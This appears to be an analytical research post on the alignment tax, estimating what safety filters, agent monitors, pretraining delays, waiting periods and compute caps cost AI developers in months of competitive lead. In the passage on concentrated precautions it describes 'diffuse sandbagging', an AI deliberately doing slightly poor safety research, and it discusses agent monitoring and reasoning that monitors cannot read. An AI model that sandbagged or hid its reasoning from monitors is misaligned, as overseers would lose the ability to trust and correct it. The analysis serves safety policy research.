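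Anthropic has cut the compute the filter uses by more than 95 per cent, but has reduced the burden on legitimate users by much less. If serving customers takes about $3 billion of compute a quarter, filtering all of that traffic would cost about $700 million a quarter at the old overhead and $30 million at the new one. At the old overhead, the filter alone could have cost more than all of Anthropic's safety research.

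### Testing, monitoring and readable reasoning

Filters that use little compute can still take a lot of work to build. *Constitutional Classifiers++* has 29 authors, all at Anthropic, though many of them presumably spent only part of the year on it. Outside testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to get past the final system, a little less than one person's working year. They made about 198,000 attempts, and testers had already sent nearly 1.5 million queries to the three other designs. Most of these costs are the same however many users a developer has, so they are a bigger burden on smaller companies.

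Monitoring AI agents is a running cost. Anthropic has one monitor that checks an agent's actions before they happen and another that reads records of what agents have done. 凤凰网 reported that in August 2026 the company analysed more than a billion agent decisions and found that the first monitor had blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in a month. The second monitor flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and about 50 of these reach a human reviewer. If each took an hour to read, they would occupy one or two people.

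Monitoring needs few staff because AI does nearly all the sorting, and only one in 2,000 flagged transcripts reaches a person. If people read every flagged transcript, spending an hour on each, the developer would need about 2,500 full-time reviewers. The number of staff needed therefore depends mostly on how much the developer trusts one AI to judge another.

Monitors also work better when they can read a model's reasoning, and keeping it readable may add to the alignment tax. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that some designs let a model reason in strings of numbers instead of words, which limits what anyone can see even if nobody has trained the model to hide anything. If such a design turned out to be faster or more capable, a developer that refused to use it would give up that advantage.

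Making a model easier to monitor can take extra compute even with an ordinary design. OpenAI's researchers found in late 2025 that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor, and that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match the ability of a larger one that reasons briefly. Replacing the larger model with the smaller one makes monitoring easier but uses more compute in total. The increase depends on the two models. For example, a smaller model that uses half as much compute per word but writes three times as many words uses 50 per cent more compute overall.

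### Spending heavily on a few actions

An overhead of 50 per cent on every action would deter many developers. But most of what an AI system does is harmless, so a developer could save the precautions that take the most compute and staff time for the few actions that could cause a catastrophe. Several heavily tested models could check those actions, or people could study them line by line.

Suppose a developer spends a hundred times the normal amount on 0.1 per cent of actions and the normal amount on the rest. If an ordinary action costs 1 unit, the average becomes

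0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 100 = 1.099

The total bill rises by about 10 per cent. In general, if a fraction f of the work costs m times as much, the overhead is f × (m − 1). Very expensive safety measures can therefore add only moderately to the total cost if they apply to few actions, which weakens the objection that a company using them must lose to one that doesn't.

The bill is sensitive to f, though, and doubles when f reaches 1 per cent. The fraction f has to be measured as a share of compute, not a count of actions. If the dangerous actions are ten times longer than average, as planning a training run might be, then 0.1 per cent of actions is about 1 per cent of the compute.

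False alarms are a bigger problem. If a detector catches every dangerous action but also flags one harmless action in a hundred, about 1.1 per cent of actions get the compute-intensive treatment. The overhead is then 109 per cent, nearly all of it spent on harmless work. Anthropic's classifiers do concentrate compute successfully, but they pass 5.5 per cent of traffic to the second check. This is practical because the second check uses little compute. If it used a hundred times as much as an ordinary answer, total compute would rise more than sixfold.

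Anthropic's agent monitoring is more encouraging. It flags about 0.1 to 0.2 per cent of agent activity for further review, so the 0.1 per cent in the example is plausible. Using a hundred times the usual resources on that share of the work would add 10 to 20 per cent to the total. However, the monitoring flags activity after the agent has acted. To use the flags for prevention, the developer would have to recognise the danger beforehand.

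A developer can make this easier by giving few agents the chance to do serious damage, much as a firm lets only a few employees authorise large payments. Permission to alter a model's parameters or switch off a monitor is fairly easy to restrict to a few agents.

Some risks don't come from any particular action. Anthropic's risk report lists "diffuse sandbagging" on safety research as one route to disaster, separately from targeted sabotage. Sandbagging means deliberately doing worse than one could. An AI that did slightly poor work on thousands of safety experiments might never take an action that looked dangerous, but the research as a whole would mislead the company. Precautions would then have to cover all of the safety research. If that research used 6 per cent of the compute, and the precautions made it need a hundred times as much, total compute use would rise about sevenfold. Concentrating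 precautions on particular actions therefore works well against theft, sabotage and other discrete acts, but poorly against AI systems that are subtly unhelpful everywhere.

### Who gives up the compute

Gan asks where extra compute for safety should come from. In the model, one developer divides its compute among capability research, safety research and serving customers, starting with shares of 50, 5 and 45 per cent. The model covers the 18 months between AI becoming able to automate coding and AI outperforming top human experts. Gan defines a catastrophe as a permanent loss of human control over AI during this period.

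The developer's compute doubles every six months. The speed of capability research depends on the square root of the compute it gets, so halving its share slows it to about 71 per cent of its former pace. Half of what the developer ordinarily learns about safety comes without any dedicated compute, for instance from studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share, s. Relative to a 5 per cent share, the speed of learning is

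y = ½ + ½ √(s / 5%)

Learning reduces the danger at every later time by the same proportion, which is about 8 per cent for a month of learning at the ordinary speed.

A regulator then lets customers lose up to 11.5 per cent of the value they would have got from AI over the 18 months. This allows a constant safety share of 14.8 per cent and leaves customers with 35.2 per cent. By the formula above, nearly tripling safety's share speeds up learning by only 36 per cent. The developer does better by using more of the safety compute early, because what it learns early lowers the risk for the rest of the period. With that timing, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 per cent. If it starts at 25 per cent, it falls to 14 per cent.

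The two results are more similar than they look, because the extra safety compute removes about half of the danger in both cases. Gan calculates the chance of catastrophe as 1 − e^(−H), where H is the danger added up over the whole period. H falls from 1.39 to 0.71 in the pessimistic case and from 0.29 to 0.15 in the optimistic case.

Gan took the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce that figure to 40 per cent, so these numbers are not forecasts. Anyone who expects much less from a year's pause should also expect much less from the extra compute.

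Whether the developer's lead shrinks depends on whether the compute comes from customers or from capability research. If it comes from customers, research keeps its 50 per cent share and every milestone arrives on time, so the tax in months, T, is zero. Taking compute from research delays the milestones. Near the 50 per cent share, each percentage point taken from research delays the end of the period by about 0.11 months, or three days. Taking all of the extra 9.8 points from research would delay it by about 1.2 months on Gan's formula, and halving the research share would delay it by 4.1 months.

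Slowing research gives safety knowledge longer to build up before each new capability arrives, so a point of compute taken from research removes 25 per cent more danger than a point taken from customers. But it also makes customers wait longer for better models and for the compute that will be freed when the research finishes. With Gan's starting shares, it is better to take compute from customers if they can use most of the freed compute later. If they can't, some should come from research too.

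The answer also changes if research initially takes more than about 64 per cent of the compute. In the company accounts that Gan cites, at least 73 per cent of compute spending went on something other than paying customers. That share includes internal use as well as research, but it suggests that a real developer may be past the point where the answer changes. Gan's comparison counts services lost to customers but leaves out the value of the developer's lead. Taking compute for safety from research could therefore reduce those services the least, but research may also be the use of compute that a leading company most wants to protect.

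Taking compute from customers may not protect the lead for long either. Gan treats the supply of compute as fixed because developers sign contracts for it years ahead, which is reasonable for 18 months. But customers in the example lose more than a fifth of their compute, well above the 10 per cent tax that worried Leike. If customers leave for a rival, the developer will have less money for its next compute contracts and the rival will have more.

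The model has no active rival and only caps the delay to any milestone at 12 months. A companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), adds a rival that keeps racing. For the leader alone, a ceiling on risk lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 65 per cent, and a waiting period before new models are allowed to help with research lowers it to 68 per cent. With the rival included, the ceiling raises the worldwide chance from 80 to 97 per cent and the waiting period raises it to 87 per cent, because much more of the danger then comes from the rival.

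## How costs convert into months of lead

An alignment tax can be a filter that adds 1 per cent to a developer's compute, a 4-point drop in a model's score on a mathematics test, or a six-week delay to the start of a training run. Adding these taxes together or using them in the inequality T ≤ w × L requires converting each into months, and each kind needs its own conversion.

### Extra compute

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If a new algorithm gets the same result with half the chips, a developer's effective compute doubles even if it buys no more chips.

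Suppose that a rival's effective compute grows g-fold a year. After t months it has multiplied by g^(t/12). Now suppose that safety measures make the leader use k times as much compute for the same result, which has the same effect as dividing its effective compute by k. The rival gains that much ground when g^(t/12) = k. Taking logarithms and solving for t gives the cost in months:

T = 12 × ln k / ln g

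Here ln is the natural logarithm, and g is the rival's growth rate, not the leader's.

If g is 10, for example, a 10 per cent overhead (k = 1.1) gives a T of 12 × 0.095 / 2.303, or 0.5 months. Doubling the compute uses up 3.6 months of lead, and increasing it tenfold uses up 12, because the rival takes a year to grow tenfold. Each further doubling uses up another 3.6 months, so even very large overheads amount to a year or two rather than decades.

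If a developer diverts a share of its compute to safety, k is 1 / (1 − share). Anthropic estimated that safety research used about 6 per cent of its research compute. Diverting that share gives k = 1.064 and shortens the developer's lead by 0.3 months, or about ten days.

A developer with a 10 per cent compute overhead on every model it trains stays two weeks behind where it would have been. The delay doesn't accumulate with each model, because the developer's effective compute still grows at the same rate as before, from a slightly lower level.

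The formula also assumes that the compute would otherwise have gone into training, but filters run on chips that serve customers. Anthropic's older filter against weapons questions added 23.7 per cent to the compute needed to run a model, which the formula converts to 1.1 months of lost lead. The newer one adds about 1 per cent, or a day and a half. Filters reduce the lead only if the developer moves chips from training to make up for this extra compute, so both figures are upper limits for a company that uses less compute on customers than on training.

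### A slower pace of research

Safety work can also slow a developer's research. If the leader moves a fraction d more slowly than its rival for H months, it makes (1 − d) × H months of progress while the rival makes H. The difference is

T = d × H

A 10 per cent slowdown lasting two years reduces a developer's lead by 2.4 months. Unlike the loss from a compute overhead, this loss keeps growing for as long as the slowdown lasts.

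Diverted compute can work either way, depending on what the chips were doing before. If they would have gone into a training run, the one-off formula applies. If they would have run experiments, researchers test fewer ideas each month and progress slows. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula of Ryan Greenblatt's in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

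labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Labour here includes the work of AI systems as well as people. Taking away 6 per cent of the compute reduces the pace to 0.94^0.45, or 97.3 per cent, of its original level, a slowdown of 2.7 per cent. Over two years the developer loses about 0.7 months this way, twice the one-off loss. The loss from the slowdown overtakes the one-off loss after about a year.

By the same formula, moving a tenth of research labour from capabilities to safety slows capabilities research to 0.9^0.55, or about 94 per cent, of its previous pace. After a year, the developer would be about 0.7 months behind where it would otherwise have been. Moving a tenth of the compute would slow research slightly less.

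A slowdown delays a milestone by more than the progress lost by its original date, because the developer has to make up that progress at the slower pace too. If the pace falls by a constant fraction d, a milestone that was N months away arrives N × d / (1 − d) months late. With a 10 per cent slowdown, a developer has lost 2.4 months of progress after two years, but a milestone that was two years away arrives 2.7 months late.

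Growing compute shortens the delay. In Gan's model, halving the research share slows research to 71 per cent of its former pace. By this formula, that would delay an endpoint 18 months away by 7.5 months. Gan's model gives a delay of only 4.1 months, because compute keeps doubling and the developer does the postponed work with many more chips than it would have had earlier.

### Calendar delays

A delay of six weeks sounds as if it should cost six weeks. It does only if the delayed task lies on the critical path, the chain of tasks that determines when the whole project finishes. If the task had some slack, meaning time to spare before it held anything else up, then

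T = delay − slack

or zero if the slack is larger. Suppose that a company needs eight weeks to test a new model, but would have spent six weeks anyway on the software to serve it to customers. If the two jobs run side by side, the testing costs two weeks.

In Jan Leike's account of training GPT-3 to follow instructions, the steps ran in sequence, so an extra week on almost any of them delayed the whole project by a week. By contrast, a monitor that reads an agent's records after the agent has finished uses chips and staff without delaying the work.

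The critical path also depends on what developers are racing for. If researchers can use a finished model inside the company while testers examine it, a late release reduces sales but barely slows research. A waiting period on using the model for research has the opposite effect, because the company may sell the model immediately but can't use it to improve later models until the period ends.

### Lost performance

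A loss of performance can be converted into months of lead by dividing it by the monthly rise in the same measure. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, applies this method to a chart of Anthropic's models by the evaluation organisation METR. The chart uses a capability index, which combines results from many tests into a single scale. Two of the unreleased models on the chart were 1.6 to 1.7 points away from public models with the same dates. The index was rising by 29 points a year, or about 2.4 a month, so the gap was worth about three weeks of progress. If safety training lowered a model's index by that much, the alignment tax would be about three weeks.

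The better safety-training methods lower scores on ordinary tests by 0 to 4 percentage points. Those losses can't go straight into this calculation, because a point on a mathematics test is not equivalent to a point on the index. A loss on the mathematics test has to be divided by the rate at which the rival's models are improving on that test. If they gain 2 points a month, a 4-point loss takes two months off the lead. On a test where every frontier model already scores close to 100 per cent, the monthly gain is nearly zero, so the division gives an absurdly large answer.

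Even on a good index, the rate at which points convert to months varies between developers. In late 2026, nostalgebraist noted in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the Epoch Capabilities Index shows one sharp acceleration each for OpenAI and Anthropic. The slope for OpenAI's models roughly doubled in 2024, and the slope for Anthropic's did so in late 2025. A given loss of points therefore equaled about twice as many months of Anthropic's progress in early 2025 as a year later.

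The number of months also depends on how capability is measured. Epoch AI, the research group behind that index, found that progress sped up around the arrival of reasoning models on three of four measures. The exception was a set of programming tasks that allow a model only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggested that developers had not focused their recent training on such tasks. A developer that fell behind on them would need longer to catch up.

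### How fast progress is, and what happens when it speeds up

Ho and colleagues (2025) estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that better algorithms yield about a sixfold gain each year. If training compute stayed constant, g would be 6. If training compute also grows by two thirds a year, g is 10. If it quadruples each year, as Josh You found Anthropic's compute spending was doing, g is 24.

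Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and outsiders' estimates were typically too high. This suggests that training compute has grown more slowly than total spending, which makes 10 a more reasonable round number than 24. All three are still worth comparing, because g may be changing quickly.

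| Cost in months | g = 6 | g = 10 | g = 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 per cent of compute diverted | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 10 per cent overhead | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Doubled compute | 4.6 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| Tenfold compute | 15.4 | 12.0 | 8.7 |

When the rival improves faster, a given compute overhead takes fewer months off the developer's lead, but each month of delay means a larger loss of capability. One month corresponds to a 16 per cent gain in effective compute when g is 6, 21 per cent when g is 10 and 30 per cent when g is 24.

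Faster progress shortens the lead and the delay from a safety overhead in the same proportion, so it doesn't make the overhead easier to absorb. Suppose the leader has ten times its rival's effective compute. If effective compute grows tenfold a year (g = 10), this is a 12-month lead, and a safety overhead that doubles the compute required uses 3.6 months of it. At g = 24, the lead is 8.7 months and the same overhead uses 2.6. Both are 30 per cent of the lead, because g cancels out when the gap and the overhead are both multiples of compute.

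Unlike safety measures that use chips, a fixed delay takes up a larger share of the lead as g rises. If people need three months to study a model before the company can go on, the delay uses 25 per cent of the lead at a g of 10 and 34 per cent at a g of 24. A developer that expects progress to speed up should therefore worry less about measures that use chips and more about those that delay work.

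Progress may have sped up a great deal. OpenAI published the log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, of 13 of its models. This measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

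If a safety measure raises log-perplexity by 0.01, a rival would need 5.5 months to improve by that much at the older rate of about 0.002 per month, or about three and a half weeks at the newer rate of 0.013 per month.

That doesn't mean g itself has risen as steeply. If log-perplexity falls in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, a sevenfold steeper line would raise a g of 10 to 10 million, which is hard to believe as a lasting rate. The older line was probably unusually shallow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and that nearly all its progress in that time came from later stages of training and the move to reasoning models.

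The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, goes further, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep line is a one-off catch-up and would be the wrong basis for converting costs in 2027. The line's shape may also come partly from the measurement, a worry raised by the philosopher Toby Ord. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI acknowledges that its test text is small.

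Broader measures don't show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a METR note hypothesizing that this is because models differ in how well they use longer answers. Kaplan's account of pretraining loss gives a simpler reason for caution, since loss describes the model before the reinforcement learning that teaches it to solve problems and write code. A capability index is safer for converting a tax into months where one exists, and pretraining loss is useful mainly for costs that fall on pretraining.

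### The AI Futures Project's estimates

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has modelled several ways of slowing a leading company. The estimates for delays and waiting periods come from Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, and the estimate for a cap on research compute comes from Dean and Larsen.

| Measure | What arrives later | Estimated delay |
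|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks |
| 14-day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | about 2 months |
| 60–90-day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | about 3.5–5 months |
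| 15 per cent cap on capability research's share of compute | The intelligence explosion | about a year |

An intelligence explosion is a runaway acceleration in which AI systems build better AI systems. To reach the first milestone, an AI has to match the best human AI researchers. Lifland's figures are medians across wide ranges of outcomes. The longer waiting period, as modelled, starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model, which Lifland calls a generous assumption.

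Such a model requires estimates of how much compute goes to research, how fast total compute grows, how strongly research responds to compute, and how much a better AI speeds up the research that produces the next one. The last of these can matter a lot. By the end of the 18 months in Gan's model, the AI does research ten times as fast as it did at the start with the same compute.

#### Why six weeks shrinks to days

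The estimate for the late pretraining run assumes that research continues during the six weeks. The run then uses what researchers learned in the meantime, so it produces a better model than the company would have trained earlier. Other work on existing models continues too. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared openly released reasoning models whose pretraining was equally good and found that they still improved about 52 per cent as fast as the best open models overall (range 35 to 75 per cent). If this carries over to the leading companies, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, even a permanent limit on pretraining would at most halve the speed of progress.

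What the company does lose is six weeks of help from the new model. Suppose that research runs at speed v with the old model and at speed V with the new one. Using the old model for a further D days costs

D × (1 − v / V)

days. If the new model makes research 5 per cent faster, 42 days without it cost 2 days. If it makes research 8 per cent faster, they cost 3. The AI Futures Project's simulation is more elaborate than this, but the sum shows how six weeks can reasonably become 2 or 3 days. It also shows when the estimate would be wrong. If the new model doubled the speed of research, the same delay would cost three weeks. Lifland thinks that the simulation somewhat underestimates the delay.

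#### Why two weeks can grow to four

A waiting period applies to every model, so the delays add up. Suppose each generation of AI takes 8 units of research, and each new model doubles the speed of research from a starting rate of 1 unit a month. The first four generations then take 8, 4, 2 and 1 months, or 15 in total. If the company has to wait a month before using each new model, it spends the first month of work on the second generation using the old, slower AI. It completes 1 unit that month instead of 2, so the second generation finishes half a month late. Each later generation adds another half month, so the fourth model arrives after 16.5 months and the fifth would be two months late.

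This fits the AI Futures Project's results, where a 14-day waiting period delays the earlier milestone by about 14 days and the later one by twice that. It also explains why a waiting period can cause so little delay at first, when each model is only slightly better than the last and v / V is close to 1.

#### Why a cap works sooner

A compute cap slows research from the first day. Dean and Larsen would count towards the cap any compute that improves capabilities, including experiments, data filtering and the training of more capable models, even if the work also helps safety. In their example of an unrestricted company, such work takes 66 per cent of compute. Cutting that share to 15 per cent would leave the work with 23 per cent of its original compute, and research would then run at 51 per cent of its former pace, according to the formula Tadepalli uses. A milestone a year away would arrive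 a little more than 11 months late, close to Dean and Larsen's rough estimate of a year. In Gan's 18-month scenario, where compute keeps doubling, the same cut would cause a delay of about nine months.

In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), elifland and romeo (the LessWrong names of two AI Futures Project forecasters) rate a cap as similar to a waiting period or slightly better. Politics aside, they would combine the two, because the cap has an immediate effect and the waiting period a longer-term one. A developer can use the compute freed by a cap to serve customers and do safety research. In a milder example from Dean and Larsen, with capability research at 20 per cent of compute, customers' share rises from 19 to 51 per cent and safety research's from 4 to 11.

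### Is six weeks a lot?

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei calls Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If all six weeks came off a three-month lead, the delay would use up nearly half of it. By Lifland's estimate, the delay would use up about 3 per cent of that lead.

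Both figures can be right, because one applies to commercial competition and the other to research progress. If a rival's next model goes on sale six weeks sooner relative to Anthropic's, Anthropic may lose customers and revenue, whatever happens to research. The smaller figure is the relevant one for when dangerous capabilities arrive, unless the new model would have sped up research by much more than 5 or 10 per cent. A delay that shortens the lead by only days can still be useful for safety, since staff have the whole six weeks to improve security before the run begins.

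One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later training anyway. If so, the delay might have barely set Anthropic back. Another reader pointed out that, according to Amodei's essay, Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. That could easily be the larger tax. If those researchers made up a tenth of its research labour, moving them would set Anthropic back about 0.7 months over a year, seven to ten times the setback that Lifland attributes to the late training run.

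### Where the conversion breaks down

The formulas work best for small costs over short periods, when the rival continues at the same pace whatever the leader does. They become unreliable when one input to research runs short, when early losses compound, or when the rival's progress depends on the leader.

How much a safety measure delays a developer depends on what limits its research. Tadepalli points out that research needs both chips to test ideas and researchers to come up with ideas worth testing. If compute were the only limit, diverting 6 per cent of it would slow progress by 6 per cent, and the developer would lose 1.4 months over two years. If good ideas were the only limit, it would lose no time. The estimate of 0.7 months lies between these because the formula lets labour and compute partly replace each other.

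How far they can do so is in dispute. METR attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI, while Tadepalli puts the share below 50 per cent after allowing for the growth in research compute. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson notes that extra labour has already roughly doubled the speed of research without running into a shortage of compute. He takes this as evidence against the strictest bottleneck views, but still thinks a shortage could appear later. If it does, using experiment chips for safety work will delay a developer much more than it does now, while moving staff to safety will delay it less.

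Compounding is a problem for the one-off formula in particular, which assumes that a leader with a slightly worse model improves as fast as before. Once AI does much of the research, a worse model also slows the research. In Gan's scenario, research speeds up tenfold over the whole course. If it speeds up at a constant proportional rate, a developer that is 5 per cent of the course behind does research about 11 per cent more slowly, so it falls further behind even without new safety measures. A safety measure that sets the leader back two weeks today could therefore end up setting it back a month or more, which the formula does not account for.

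When a rival relies on copying the leader, a delay can shorten the lead by less than the length of the delay. The rival can distil the leader's model, by training its own model on the answers, or steal the leader's algorithms. The AI Futures Project argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. If half of a rival's progress comes from copying, and that half stops when the leader stops, a four-month delay shortens the lead by only two months. But a rival that copies well can also catch up faster than its own research would allow, which makes any lead harder to keep.

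A lead in months can also be a poor measure of who is ahead. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's real advantage over China is about nine times as much AI compute, rather than a few months of research. Under the one-off formula, a ninefold advantage is worth 11 months at a g of 10. But the benefit continues after those 11 months, because the extra chips keep speeding up research. Under Tadepalli's formula, research with nine times the compute and equal labour is about 2.7 times as fast, so a country with that advantage could make up a three-month delay in less than two months. A company could not count on doing the same, because the ninefold advantage is spread across many competing American firms. Parrack also considers the objection that China might pool its compute when the United States can't.

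## How large the leads between AI developers are

Amodei estimated in November 2026 that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If he is right, a leading company could bear a much larger alignment tax before falling behind Chinese developers than before falling behind its American competitors. Amodei runs one of these companies and is arguing for a slower pace, so his estimate is worth checking against other measurements.

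Whether one AI developer leads another, and by how much, depends on the two being compared and the measure used. One company can be three months ahead of another at programming and a month behind at mathematics. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities the American lead over China covers, how big it is and how long it will last.

### Ways of measuring a lead

The most direct measure of a lead is how long a rival takes to match the leader's score. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in December 2024. Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed it on 31 March 2025 with 144.6, so o1's lead lasted about three and a half months. Google's lead over OpenAI lasted 16 days, until o3 came out and scored 147.1. The order of Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 is uncertain, because their 90 per cent ranges overlap.

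Nobody can measure a lead this way until it is over, so a current lead has to be estimated from the gap in index points. Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. A rival improving at that pace takes a little under a month to gain each point.

Pretraining loss measures something narrower, which is how well a model predicts the next word in a text. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words, and its loss on "chocolate" is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to that word. A probability of 40 per cent gives a loss of 0.92 and 50 per cent gives 0.69, so lower is better. The loss for a whole text is the average over its words. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed using loss to compare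 developers.

OpenAI's own models show how badly loss and capability can disagree. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) sets the losses beside scores on Anthropic's version of the capability index:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower on the index. At the rate Cotra and Denain fitted to OpenAI's losses up to early 2026, GPT-4.5 was about 14 months ahead of o3, but at Epoch AI's rate of 14 index points a year, it was about 10 months behind. The two estimates differ because of o3's reinforcement learning, which loss doesn't capture. If two developers put different amounts of effort into reinforcement learning, comparing their models' losses could easily rank the wrong developer ahead.

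A more basic problem is that losses can't be compared directly between companies. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's warning that only the shapes of Anthropic's and OpenAI's curves can be compared, because each company tests on its own data and in its own units. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model, has a loss of 0.237 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761, but this gap doesn't show that Anthropic is far ahead. Mowshowitz points out that losses also depend on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into pieces for the model to predict. If it cuts a sentence into fewer pieces, each piece is harder to predict.

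Loss could become a worse guide if companies agreed to limit it, as Pachocki suggests. Kaplan argues that a developer could make its loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, because customers don't pay for low loss. A developer could score worse on a capability index only by weakening its product or lying about the result.

Loss is more useful for comparing models from one company, including those it has not released. Anthropic's curve includes three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. The August model had a loss of 0.238, almost the same as Fable 5.2's in November. The September model scored 181.8 on the index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2. So Anthropic had capabilities like Fable 5.2's two or three months before the public did.

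OpenAI seems to be in a similar position. Its unreleased November model has a loss of 0.732, which is 0.029 below GPT-6.2 Astra's. At the faster rate Cotra and Denain found for 2026, that difference is a little over two months of progress.

### Between the leading American developers

Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch AI's index when Anthropic released it on 9 November 2026. The previous record was 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). At the usual rate, a five-point gain takes about four months.

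But GPT-6 Astra is no longer OpenAI's best model. GPT-6.2 Astra, also from November, scored 176.4 on Anthropic's index, 3 points below Fable 5.2. OpenAI's models had gained about 27 points in the 19 months since o3, or 1.4 a month, so a 3-point gap is about two months of progress. The real gap may be smaller, because Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public ones.

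The two indices sometimes differ on who is ahead. On Anthropic's index, Claude Opus 5.5 scored a point higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, but Bogaart and colleagues give a 72 per cent probability that even the earlier GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Opus 5.5. They are much surer of the larger gaps, giving a 99 per cent probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. A lead of a point or two is therefore hard to distinguish from no lead.

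Leads between these companies also change quickly. nostalgebraist thinks OpenAI and then Anthropic each took the lead by accelerating. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates that Anthropic made about half a year's normal progress in two months with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A single release with a jump that size could create or erase a four-month lead.

Amodei's "few months" therefore looks right for Anthropic and OpenAI. Google has published no loss curve, which makes its position harder to judge.

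### Between American and Chinese developers

Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months on Epoch AI's index between 2023 and about the end of 2025. The gap stayed between four and 14 months. The average falls within Amodei's range of 6 to 12 months, though the full range on the index is wider.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concludes instead that the gap between the top American and Chinese models has almost closed. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) puts the gap at 2.7 per cent, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023.

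A small difference in score can represent a long lead. GPT-6 Astra's score on Epoch AI's index is less than 3 per cent below Fable 5.2's, which corresponds to a gap of about four months. Stanford HAI notes that AI progress is outpacing the tests meant to measure it. A test can't show how much better one model is than another when both get nearly everything right. I would give Epoch AI's estimate more weight here because it is in months.

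The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026, and how the model compares with its US rivals depends heavily on the choice of test. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) reports that, on 35 benchmarks whose results Moonshot published, Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5, then about a month old, on 12. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) quotes analysts who thought the model could narrow the gap to weeks.

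A week after the announcement, the American and British governments' AI testing bodies published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). One of the tests, ExploitBench, measures whether a model can build a complete attack from a known software flaw. Shen (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3's overall score was 32.2 per cent, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the leading American models.

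I trust the governments' results more than Moonshot's, because Moonshot chose which results to publish and any developer can train its models to score highly on well-known benchmarks. But the governments' results cover only cyberattacks, and nobody can convert a 44-point gap into months without knowing how fast Chinese models improve on the same tests. The governments' results suggest that the lead in a dangerous capability can be larger than the lead in general ability.

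More recently, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible gap at up to nine months. Chinese developers face pressures that include export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation.

### Between closed and open-weight models

In May, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, whose parameters anybody can download, had been an average of four months behind the best closed models since January 2026, and an average of 8 points behind on the index. In October 2025, it had found a gap of three months.

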